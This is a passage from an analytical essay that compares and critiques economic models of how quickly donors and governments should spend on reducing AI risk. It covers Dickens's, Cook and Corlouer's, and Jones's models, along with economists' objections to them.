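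The 2026 model has no difficulty parameter. If Dickens knew the date of the singularity, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects while later ones benefit from better information. Since he doesn't, he averages over the possible dates. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or ten, he spends half his money at 20% a year and half at 10%, so he gives away 15% of the total each year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. He also leaves out investment returns. One commenter objected, expecting funds that invest in AI to return 50–100% a year.

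Donors are having the same argument about much larger sums. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) describes a draft in which the philosopher Will MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%, partly because total philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI. Dickens's 2021 model cannot represent this argument because its single fund stands for all donors and receives no new money.

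### One catastrophe and a fixed requirement

Dickens thinks his most important assumptions may be that there is only one possible extinction event and that the long-term value of the future is bounded. He considers it more realistic to model extinction as a continuing risk, as Tom Sittler's 2018 paper *The expected value of the long-term future* does. However, after about 200 hours on the problem, he had not found a model of this kind that he could solve and that let the fund choose its spending in each period. He could solve a version that limited the choice to spending now or a century from now, but the answer was of little use in deciding what donors should do.

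The model includes only one extinction event, so a fund that has done enough research by the time AGI arrives never needs to protect humanity again. This assumption is reasonable if friendly AGI would prevent all later catastrophes. If it wouldn't, the fund would need to keep some of its capital for later risks, and surviving the arrival of AGI would be worth less.

In the model, the required effort is also the same whenever AGI arrives and however capable it is. If $10 billion of research would make AGI safe in 2030, the same $10 billion would be enough in 2130, even if the later system were far more powerful. This favours waiting, because a fund that earns 5% a year for 50 years can buy about 11 times as much research as it could at the start. If the requirement also grew elevenfold, the fund would be no closer to meeting it. The model also assumes that research never becomes outdated,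 which favours spending early because early work keeps its full value.

### When people are scarcer than money

In the model, the fund can turn any amount of money into research immediately. If the fund had to train researchers first, it would need to start spending earlier, and waiting 50 years before paying for any research would be much riskier. AI safety seemed to be short of people more than money, so the commenter Alex HT asked how much of the available labour should go to research and how much to recruiting more people.

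Dickens replied that the model could use recruitment in place of investment. His example includes the only figure he gives for difficulty in the essay or its discussion. He assumed that the current workforce was 1% of the median requirement, that recruitment would make it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. The best plan was then to do nothing but recruit until 2050 and to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research after that. The workforce would grow about 200-fold by 2050 and reach twice the median requirement. Probably no research field could grow so quickly for so long.

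The plan also carries at least a 50% chance of human extinction. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before its median date, and the success curve is zero when nobody has done any research.

Dickens noticed a different problem. The model uses up researchers' labour as if it were money, but researchers can keep working for many years. He changed the program so that labour spent on research shrinks by 3% a year, because some people retire or quit. After a decade, 100 people doing research become 74, while 100 people recruiting become 619. The best plan was still to spend three decades only recruiting. From 2050 to 2080, about 30% of labour per decade then went to research, and after that nearly everyone returned to recruiting. Dickens was not sure that he had modelled this correctly.

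## Cook and Corlouer's model: an S-shaped chance of success

Dickens assumed that a fund can immediately turn any amount of money into research, and that the research never goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer dropped both assumptions in 2022. They kept the single funder but gave no value to money left over after AGI, so the funder maximises the chance that AGI goes well.

The model has around 40 inputs that users can change, and the published results depend on Tristan Cook's guesses for them. Cook warns that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

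### From money to preparedness

The funder buys two things, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the safety community controls. Influence is the community's control over how companies and governments develop AGI, for example through personal connections or policy. Spending builds up both stocks, and both lose value over time:

yearly change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

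yearly change in influence = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

R and I are the two stocks, and x_R and x_I are the year's spending on each, in millions of dollars. Because of the term I^0.3, further influence costs less for people who already have some. The factor c falls as more groups compete to influence AI developers. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and will eventually buy only 2% as much.

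The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce strongly diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending raises that year's research output by 23%, and doubling influence spending raises influence output by 15%. If the funder has $4 billion and raises research spending from $120 million (3%) to $1.4 billion (35%), the year's research output only about doubles.

These exponents apply to each year separately, so the pace of spending matters as well as the total. Leaving depreciation aside, $1 billion spread evenly over ten years buys about 40 units of research, while the same amount spent in a single year buys about 8. The same research therefore costs more when researchers have less time, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's and Dickens's models the required effort is a fixed sum of money, however quickly people spend it.

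The two stocks combine into a single number called preparedness, S:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily each can replace the other. If ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is very negative, whichever stock is scarcer limits preparedness. Cook chose 0.3, reasoning that the problem is mainly technical but that solving it in practice also takes influence over AI developers.

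### The logistic curve and its three settings

If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well follows a logistic curve:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. Each extra unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by e^l. When success is unlikely, its probability grows by almost the same factor, so each unit adds more to the probability than the one before. Beyond S₀, each unit adds less to the probability than the one before.

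The version of the model on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped fund the work, has two errors that anyone rebuilding it will need to correct. The technical section omits the reciprocal from the logistic formula, which would produce probabilities above 1, although a simplified version of the model earlier in the text includes it. The influence equation has the wrong sign, which would make influence grow by 25% a year, when the text makes clear that it should shrink.

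The funder does not know when AGI will arrive, so they maximise the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by probability and discounted at 2% a year. The discount mainly represents the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. It makes success in 2100 worth 21% as much as success in 2022.

A logistic success curve is equivalent to a difficulty distribution. It describes someone whose beliefs about the required preparedness form a bell-like curve centred on S₀, with a wider spread when l is smaller. Users do not enter S₀ directly. They enter the chance of success if AGI came this year, along with the steepness, and these two numbers determine how far away even odds are:

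S₀ − S = ln((1 − Q) ÷ Q) ÷ l

The slope of the curve at today's preparedness is l × Q × (1 − Q). Cook and Corlouer published three settings, which imply the distances and slopes in the last two columns.

| Setting | Chance of success if AGI came that year | Steepness l | Units of preparedness needed for even odds | Gain from one more unit today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.75 percentage points |
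| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 0.90 percentage points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 0.19 percentage points |

One more unit of preparation is worth about twenty times as much in the easy setting as in the hard one. Much of this gap arises because the settings differ in steepness as well as in the starting chance of success. With a 4% chance of success today and a steepness of 0.20, the world would be only 16 units from even odds, closer than in the medium setting. The hard setting therefore makes two separate assumptions, that the world is poorly prepared and that each further unit of preparation helps little.

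Cook and Corlouer don't convert these distances into money, but their simplified version, in which research is the only stock and keeps its value, allows a rough conversion. Reaching even odds through ten years of steady spending would then cost about $1.4 million in the easy setting, $140 million in the medium one and $4.8 billion in the hard one. Over five years, each total would be five times as large.

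A twelvefold range in units therefore becomes a 3,500-fold range in dollars, which is slightly wider than the narrowest distribution that passes Cotton-Barratt's test for deep uncertainty. The $1.4 million figure is hard to believe. It results from the exponent of 0.3, which makes the first few dollars of each year extremely productive.

### How fast to spend

The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were:

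| Setting | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% a year | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. Research and influence each receive roughly half of the money in every case. For comparison, Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year.

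Greater difficulty favors faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but slower spending if the median date is 2040 or 2050. This is largely due to the shape of the success curve. In the hard setting, the world starts on the flat left-hand part of the curve, where a little extra preparedness achieves almost nothing. A funder who expects AGI within eight years can reach the steeper part only by spending heavily at once. A funder with twenty or thirty years can let the money grow first, at a rate Cook sets at 20% a year initially and 8.5% eventually. In the easy setting, the world is already near the steep part, so spending now helps a good deal even if AGI comes unexpectedly early.

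The AGI date matters more if alignment is assumed to be hard. Moving the median date from 2030 to 2050 cuts the best spending rate from 35% to less than 10% if alignment is hard, but only from 25% to 15% if it is easy.

A very low chance of success can reverse the advice for short timelines. In one example, AGI has a median date of 2030, the chance of success today is 0.1% and a 50% chance is 69 units away. If research can largely replace influence and the discount rate is low, the funder does best to save, in case AGI comes late enough for the money to make a difference. Cook and Corlouer found few such cases. Conversely, spending quickly makes sense even when AGI is probably far off if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive or losing its value.

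Under constant spending, a funder spends 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year. The best schedule improves on this by the following amounts:

| Median date of AGI | Gain if alignment is easy | Gain if medium | Gain if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These are relative gains in the discounted chance of success, so a gain of 39.3% would raise a 20% chance to about 28%. Cook and Corlouer consider them lower bounds, partly because their program may have missed better schedules. Their discussion section puts the gain at around 30% for the medium setting with a 2040 median, twice the figure in their table.

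The gains are smallest when alignment is hard. A funder who accepts the hard setting and a median AGI date of 2050 loses almost nothing by spending 4% a year, because no spending schedule raises the chance of success much. The argument that funders were spending far too little is therefore strongest for people who expect AGI soon and think alignment is easy or moderately difficult.

### Uncertainty about the inputs

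Each entry in these tables assumes that the funder knows which setting is correct. In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation that draws nearly all inputs from distributions, including the success curve and investment returns. If the funder must keep one rate forever, the best choice is 4–6% a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best plan is about 8% a year before then and about 6% afterwards.

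These rates are much lower than most of the rates for a known difficulty and date. The bottom of the 4–6% range matches the constant 4% in the earlier comparison. The results still support spending more than 3%, but a funder already spending 4% would have little reason to change. Cook used few samples and warns that more would make the results more reliable.

The simulation also includes a "fire alarm", a short period when the funder knows AGI is about to arrive and can spend some of the remaining money. Without this option, the best spending rates would probably be higher. In the main model, with its fixed inputs, an alarm that lets the funder spend 10% of its money over six months raises the discounted chance of success by 36%. A longer alarm that lets it spend 20% over a year raises the chance by 56%.

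Cook intends last-minute research spending during the fire alarm to be less productive than earlier spending, and gives it an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. This works only because the model counts money in millions of dollars. Spending $500 million a year produces 6.5 units of research with an exponent of 0.3 and 1.4 with an exponent of 0.05. If the model counted in billions, the same spending would produce 0.81 and 0.97 units, making it more productive during the alarm. This problem does not affect the main results for the nine cases, which leave out the fire alarm.

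Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model, in which the community has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust. It can use up this stock to produce work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. In this model, the community should at first use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Cook and Corlouer count these results as support for faster spending, but the support is weak because much of what a funder pays for in the main model, such as training researchers, counts as saving in the alternate one.

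### What another billion dollars buys

Cook and Corlouer also varied the funder's starting money, which they put at $4 billion. For these runs they used a 10% chance of success today and a steepness of 0.15, which makes the curve somewhat steeper than in the medium setting. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average gain over the step from the row above.

| Starting money | Discounted chance of success | Gain in basis points per extra billion dollars |
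|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 3,600 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 1,300 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 790 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 490 |
| $4.4 billion | 0.332 | 375 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 340 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 83 |

The chance of success follows an S shape only when money is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The first tenfold increase in money adds 1.3 percentage points, the second 4.8, the third 22.5 and the fourth 35.1. These gains must eventually shrink because the chance cannot exceed 100%. Returns per dollar, however, diminish from the first row onwards. Success is S-shaped in preparedness, but preparedness rises too slowly with money to produce increasing returns.

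The S shape still affects when the funder should spend. With a tenth of the $4 billion, the funder does best to save and reach the steep part of the curve later. With ten times that $4 billion, it can start moving toward the steep part immediately and should spend at a much higher rate.

Comparing budgets of $4 billion and $4.4 billion gives the marginal value of a donation. The extra $400 million raises the discounted chance of success by 0.015, or 150 basis points. That is 375 basis points per billion dollars, or about $2.7 million per basis point, far less than the around $100 million per basis point that Linch was comfortable paying.

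The figure depends on the success curve, and there is no matching table for the easy or hard setting. It also assumes that the funder follows the best possible schedule for spending all its money. The extra $400 million is capital held in 2022, which can grow by about 20% a year until it is spent, so it pays for more than $400 million of work. Discounting has the opposite effect, because the undiscounted probability of success would rise by more than 0.015.

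The starting budget was uncertain. Cook and Corlouer set it at roughly 15% of the $32.3 billion they thought the effective altruism movement had. That total included the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, weeks after they published the model. Without his fortune, a 15% share would be about $2.3 billion, roughly half the original budget. In the table, a funder with half the original budget has a 22% chance of success instead of 32%, but each extra billion dollars is worth more.

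The figure also leaves out the possibility that safety work makes no difference. Cook and Corlouer distinguish worlds where AGI will go well whatever anyone does, worlds where it will go badly regardless, and worlds where effort matters, and they ask users to enter their beliefs about only the last kind. Including the other worlds would add a constant to the chance of success and scale down the effect of spending by the same factor for every spending schedule, so it would not change which schedule is best.

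This shortcut works for timing but not for cost-effectiveness. If there is a 30% chance that AGI will go well regardless of effort and a 30% chance that it will go badly regardless, effort matters in only 40% of cases, and an estimate of 375 basis points per billion falls to 150. A comparison between AI safety and another cause therefore needs to include the excluded cases.

### Why research loses value

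Without new work, the model's stock of research shrinks by 3% a year, so half of it is gone after 23 years. Cook's reasons are that research can become less relevant, for example when the dominant approach to AI changes, and that people can lose or forget it. Influence fades faster, halving every 2.8 years, because the companies that listen to safety advocates may fall behind others that don't.

To estimate how quickly research loses value, Cook asks how much of the work on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and guesses between 1% and 30%. He spreads this loss over 38 years, which gives a rate of about 3–12% a year. But 2050 is 28 years after 2022, and over 28 years the same guesses imply 4–16% a year. His 3% rate is below that range. A low rate is defensible if much safety research is more general than work on one kind of model, and Cook's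 90% confidence interval runs from 1% to 20%.

The choice of depreciation rate has large effects over a few decades. At 3% a year, 43% of the research from 2022 remains in 2050, compared with 6% at 10% a year. Depreciation also limits how large a stock of research steady spending can build. If the funder spends $100 million a year, the stock levels off at about 133 units with a 3% rate and about 40 units with a 10% rate. In a version of the model with only research, the 40-unit limit would make even odds of success permanently unreachable in the hard setting, where the world needs 64 units more than it has today. Depreciation can therefore have much the same effect as a rising requirement.

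By contrast, Gan's newer model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe from then on. In the baseline, this knowledge never depreciates and works just as well on more capable systems, though Gan relaxes both assumptions in a separate exercise.

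The two choices differ less than they seem to, because Gan's model covers only the last stage of AI development, which lasts 18 months at full speed. At 3% a year, research would lose about 4% of its value in that time. But if knowledge went out of date at 20% a year, the top of Cook's range, the loss would be about a quarter. The loss could be larger if methods change rapidly during that stage.

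### Research by other people

According to Cook and Corlouer, the model's biggest weakness is that it poorly represents research the funder does not pay for, such as work at universities. The funder can ignore this outside research if there is little of it, but the funder's own schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. This weakness is most serious for long timelines, which give other people more time to contribute.

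They suggest two rough corrections. Users can let the stock of research grow by itself, but it grows exponentially and soon becomes enormous. Alternatively, users can raise the discount rate to represent the risk that someone else solves the problem and makes the funder's work redundant. This treats the outside solution as a complete surprise, when the funder would actually see it coming. A better model would add a separate term for outside research to the equation for R.

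With a logistic curve, outside research can raise or lower the value of the funder's money. Suppose other people add 22 units of preparedness. In the medium setting, this brings the world to even odds, where the curve is steepest, and one more unit becomes almost three times as valuable. In the easy setting, it takes the world far past the middle of the curve, and one more unit becomes less than a fifth as valuable. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, other people's work always lowers the value of the next dollar. A funder who uses the logistic curve therefore needs to estimate the difficulty before deciding whether more outside research is a reason to give more or less.

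In Gan's baseline, half of the safety learning at a company's normal level of effort would continue even if the company set aside no computing power for it, for example because staff learn from studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share of computing power from 5% to 10% in this baseline speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The more learning would continue anyway, the less extra safety spending achieves.

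Outside spending also affects which timelines a funder should prepare for. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later scenarios, governments and other philanthropists have more time to notice the risk of an AI takeover and spend money on reducing it, which leaves fewer great opportunities. In the 2027 scenario, a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because new projects and researchers take time to prepare. Forethought concludes that money for reducing takeover risk probably has the most leverage if automation is closer to ten years away than two, while people who can work on the problem immediately have the most leverage on shorter timelines.

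The 35% spending rate for hard alignment and a 2030 median is doubtful because the model's only limit on how fast the funder can usefully spend is the exponent of 0.3, which stays the same every year. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that funders in 2022 had too few people to assess grants and too few projects that could absorb large sums. They expected diminishing returns to become less severe as funders built up capacity. If so, the best schedule would start more slowly and speed up later.

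The idea of a single funder has also become less realistic. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several large funders. Longview, which advises major donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in a year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million.

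Returns diminish within each year, so a funder achieves less when others spend more that year. Under the model's exponent, the first $100 million of research spending in a year buys about 4 units. If other funders have already spent $900 million that year, another $100 million buys a quarter of a unit. Each funder would therefore prefer to spend in years when the others spend little, so its best schedule depends on theirs. The model cannot represent this because it sets a single budget for the whole community.

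The model also leaves out new donors, since it assumes the community's money grows only in proportion to what it already has. Carol N expects much of the future growth to come from people who hold their wealth in shares of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and have promised to donate but cannot yet sell. If a lot of this money arrives just before AGI, existing donors have a stronger reason to spend now, while research money is scarce. Cook and Corlouer added a steady flow of new funders in preliminary experiments and doubted that it would change their recommendations much.

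They also assume that spending on safety has no effect on when AGI arrives, and that progress in AI does not make safety research easier. The first assumption leaves out one possible benefit of influence, which is that a successful policy campaign could delay AGI and give researchers more time. This could be valuable in the hard setting, where halving the time available multiplies the cost of reaching even odds by five. The second leaves out AI systems that do safety research. Users can approximate these by assuming high returns to spending during the fire alarm, but in Cook's own inputs, research money achieves very little in that period.

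## Jones's model: national spending that shrinks the risk

Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, asks what share of its income a country should spend on reducing AI risk, whereas Cook and Corlouer ask how a community with a few billion dollars should spend it. Jones concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, and the average across his simulations is 8.1%. His main results count only people who are already alive, as does Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis for governments.

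Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a statistical life when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At the same rate, Jones calculates that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $86,000), and he spreads it over two decades to reach 5% of GDP a year.

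Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP responding to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Neither argument includes the effect of spending on the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls the value-of-life reasoning "incomplete so far" for this reason, and his model adds that effect.

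### The risk function

If the country spends x, the chance that AI causes human extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx)

Part of the initial risk δ₀ remains however much the country spends. The rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises, at a rate that depends on the number of people, N, and the effectiveness of each unit of spending, α. Because α is hard to interpret, Jones calculates it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that the country would eliminate by spending its whole GDP for one year. If the risk arrives after T years, αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

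| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of life | In years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Half of the risk is removable, and the spending eliminates half of the removable part.

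Jones's model represents the difficulty of alignment with φ, the chance that a catastrophe is preventable at all, and ξ, which determines how much prevention costs. Jones cites no data for either. Both have a baseline of one half, and the simulations treat every value in the range as equally likely.

These choices imply a distribution of difficulty across the cases in which AI would kill everyone if nobody spent anything. In half of those cases, no amount of money helps. In the other half, the required effort D follows an exponential distribution with a median of one year of American GDP, about $31 trillion. In these preventable cases, the chance that $10 billion would be enough is about 1 in 4,500. Even at the top of the range for ξ, the median is $4.7 trillion, about a thousand times the $4.8 billion that gives even odds of success in Cook and Corlouer's hard setting.

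So Jones's model combines a low risk with very expensive prevention. At the baseline, the first billion dollars removes about 0.001 basis points of risk, which works out to roughly $900 billion per basis point. By comparison, Linch was comfortable paying around $100 million per basis point.

### Finding the best budget

The country divides its income y between consumption c and safety spending x. It gets utility u(c) from consumption now and, if it survives, utility V from the rest of its citizens' lives. It therefore maximises:

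u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

β discounts the future by 1% a year. At the best budget, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would cost as much utility as it gained:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Substituting the risk function gives:

e^(αNx) = αN × φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(c)

For small budgets, and with income set to 1, Jones simplifies this to a formula that can be worked by hand:

share of GDP ≈ (φδ₀ × βV ÷ u′(y)) − 1 ÷ (ξT)

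The first term is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives in ten years, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. Discounting brings it to about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying by the 1% risk and by the half that is removable gives 0.6. The second term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. Subtracting it from the first leaves 0.4, or 40% of GDP.

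That is too large for the approximation to hold. In the full equation, each dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as people give up more of it, and the removable risk gradually runs out. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

### A mismatch between years and decades

The 15.8% figure cannot be right on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. But according to the first term of the formula, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 60% of one year's GDP, and this budget would remove only part of it.

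The cause is a mismatch of units. In the risk function, income is the GDP of the whole ten-year period, so a single year's GDP counts as a tenth of it. The value of life, however, is entered as 180 years of consumption, when it would have to be 18 decades to match. Leaving it at 180 has the same effect as valuing a life at $100 million.

A check in dollars gives the same result. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% saves an expected 850,000 of America's 340 million people. At $10 million per life, that is worth $8.5 trillion, but the reduction costs $31 trillion. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each. With consistent units, the best budget in the baseline case is therefore zero.

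The correction matters less if the risk is higher. Because the model multiplies the risk by the value of life, the published answer for a 1% risk is the correct answer for a 10% risk, at least when the risk is ten years away. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones reports for a 0.5% risk is likewise correct for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Readers who accept those estimates can still use the model to justify very large budgets. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the first dollar pays for itself once the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

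The claim that a 1% risk is enough fails. Jones chose 1% to be conservative, and the figure is central to how he presents the result. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that even at 1% people would be willing to take economically large actions. But if the units are consistent and half of the 1% risk can be removed, the best budget never exceeds about 2.2% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is.

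### The published results

Jones varies one parameter at a time. These are his results for effectiveness, with the risk at 1%:

| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Removable risk eliminated | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |

As spending becomes more effective, the best budget first rises and then falls. It is small when spending achieves little, because the money is better used for consumption, and it falls once a smaller budget can eliminate most of the removable risk. A large recommended budget therefore doesn't show that safety work is cheap or effective. As the removable share of the risk grows, the best budget only rises, from 5.9% when the share is 20% to 20.8% when it is 80%.

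Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing every parameter in the earlier table from a uniform distribution. He repeated the simulations with some weight given to future people, and again with a wider range of risks.

| Simulation | Average best budget | Runs where the best budget is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
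| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Only people alive now, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the first row, fewer than 2% of runs have a best budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. The best budget jumps from zero to a large amount because the money would otherwise go to ordinary consumption in a rich country. Once the first dollar of safety spending is worth more than that consumption, many of the dollars after it are too.

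The future generation in the second row is as large as the present population, and each member's life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. Including this generation in the baseline case raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5%. With consistent units, including it raises the best budget from zero to about 5%, so whether the country should spend anything depends on whether it values future people.

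The mismatch also affects the simulations. With the same distributions but consistent units, the best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of the runs in the first row. It would also be zero in about half of the runs in the third row, where the risk can be as high as 10%.

Jones's finding that spending is justified in most scenarios also depends partly on his uniform distribution for ξ, the effectiveness of spending. Under his published formula, with everything else at its baseline, the best budget is zero if ξ is below about 15%, which has a probability of about 15% under a uniform distribution. But someone with no idea of the scale of the problem might follow Cotton-Barratt and give every order of magnitude the same probability. If ξ is log-uniform between 0.1% and 99%, the probability that it falls below 15% is about 73%.

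### What the first dollar buys

In Jones's model, the first dollar removes the most risk, but returns diminish so slowly that risk falls almost linearly with spending over any budget AI safety has ever had. After the first trillion dollars, the return per dollar has fallen by only 2.2%. The model has no cheap early opportunities of the kind that make a neglected problem attractive to donors.

Suppose instead that such opportunities exist and the first dollars remove risk at Linch's price of $100 million per basis point. The baseline has 50 basis points of removable risk, and removing one saves an expected 34,000 American lives, valued at $340 billion. The country should keep spending until removing the next basis point costs that much. On Jones's exponential curve, that happens after about $41 billion in total, or 0.013% of GDP a year for ten years. This budget would be an excellent investment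 but is far below 1% of GDP.

The same curve rules out a threshold. Suppose spending achieves nothing until the total reaches $10 trillion, and then all of the removable risk disappears. Ignoring discounting, the benefit is 1.7 million expected lives, worth $17 trillion, so spending the full $10 trillion is worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would waste about $3 trillion because the total would fall short of the threshold.

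Jones's condition for spending nothing would also give the wrong answer if safety spending had to pass a threshold before it reduced risk. The condition compares the first dollar of safety spending with the first dollar of lost consumption. That is enough on an exponential curve, because if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar will be. With a threshold, the first dollar achieves nothing even when the whole programme would be well worth its cost. A government that suspected a threshold would have to compare entire budgets and have some idea of where the threshold was.

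Jones's model also doesn't allow spending to increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year on AI risk, the world might end up worse off than with no spending at all, citing how many people who try to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it. Representing this possibility would require a curve that lets risk rise with spending.

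### Objections from other economists

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) meeting in July 2025. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (misdated 2023), he called the paper "admirably bold" and questioned most of its inputs.

One target of criticism is a rougher calculation that Jones gives before the full model. It assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying this elasticity of 0.01 by a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". Lashkari rewrites the calculation in dollars, as 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 per person, and puts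 two question marks over the step that introduces the 0.01. The $1,000 is about 1.2% of GDP if it covers one year, or 0.1% a year if it covers a decade.

Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19, when the deaths were visible and the costs were well defined. AI risk is more speculative, and it is less clear what the country would be investing in. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its risks are more predictable, yet he puts current American spending on mitigation and prevention at only 0.6–1.2%. He also lists several possible biases in the surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the framing of questions, and quotes critics who think the best-known survey reflects the views of the existential-risk community that produced it. If the surveys overstate the risk, the case for large budgets is much weaker, since with consistent units it requires a risk of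 more than about 2.4%.

Lashkari's most damaging objection to the risk function is that safety spending and AI development may not be separate choices. Jones holds the development of AI fixed and lets the country buy safety separately. Lashkari points out that most of the mitigation measures in one prominent set of proposals would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. The cost would then be the lost benefits of AI, which do not appear in any safety budget, and ξ would have no clear meaning.

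Lashkari would also like a model in which people learn about the danger over time and adjust, whereas the country in Jones's model chooses its budget once. If early research could reveal whether φ is close to zero or close to one, a modest programme might be worth funding for that information alone.

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but asks what governments actually pay to prevent extinction. Using asteroid defence as her example, she estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of a strike that would wipe out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. Putting the lower value into Jones's published formula reduces the best budget in the baseline case to zero.

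The figure may be low only because governments neglect unlikely disasters, in which case Jones's value is still the right one for deciding what they should do. Chevalier also suspects that countries leave the cost to others, because a country that prevents extinction protects the rest of the world without being paid for it. She adds that the technology for deflecting asteroids is much better defined than the technology for making AI safe. NASA tested deflection on a harmless asteroid in 2022 and measured the change in its path, but nobody has made a comparable measurement of ξ.

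Neither Lashkari nor Chevalier mentions the mismatch between years and decades.

### Jones's later statements

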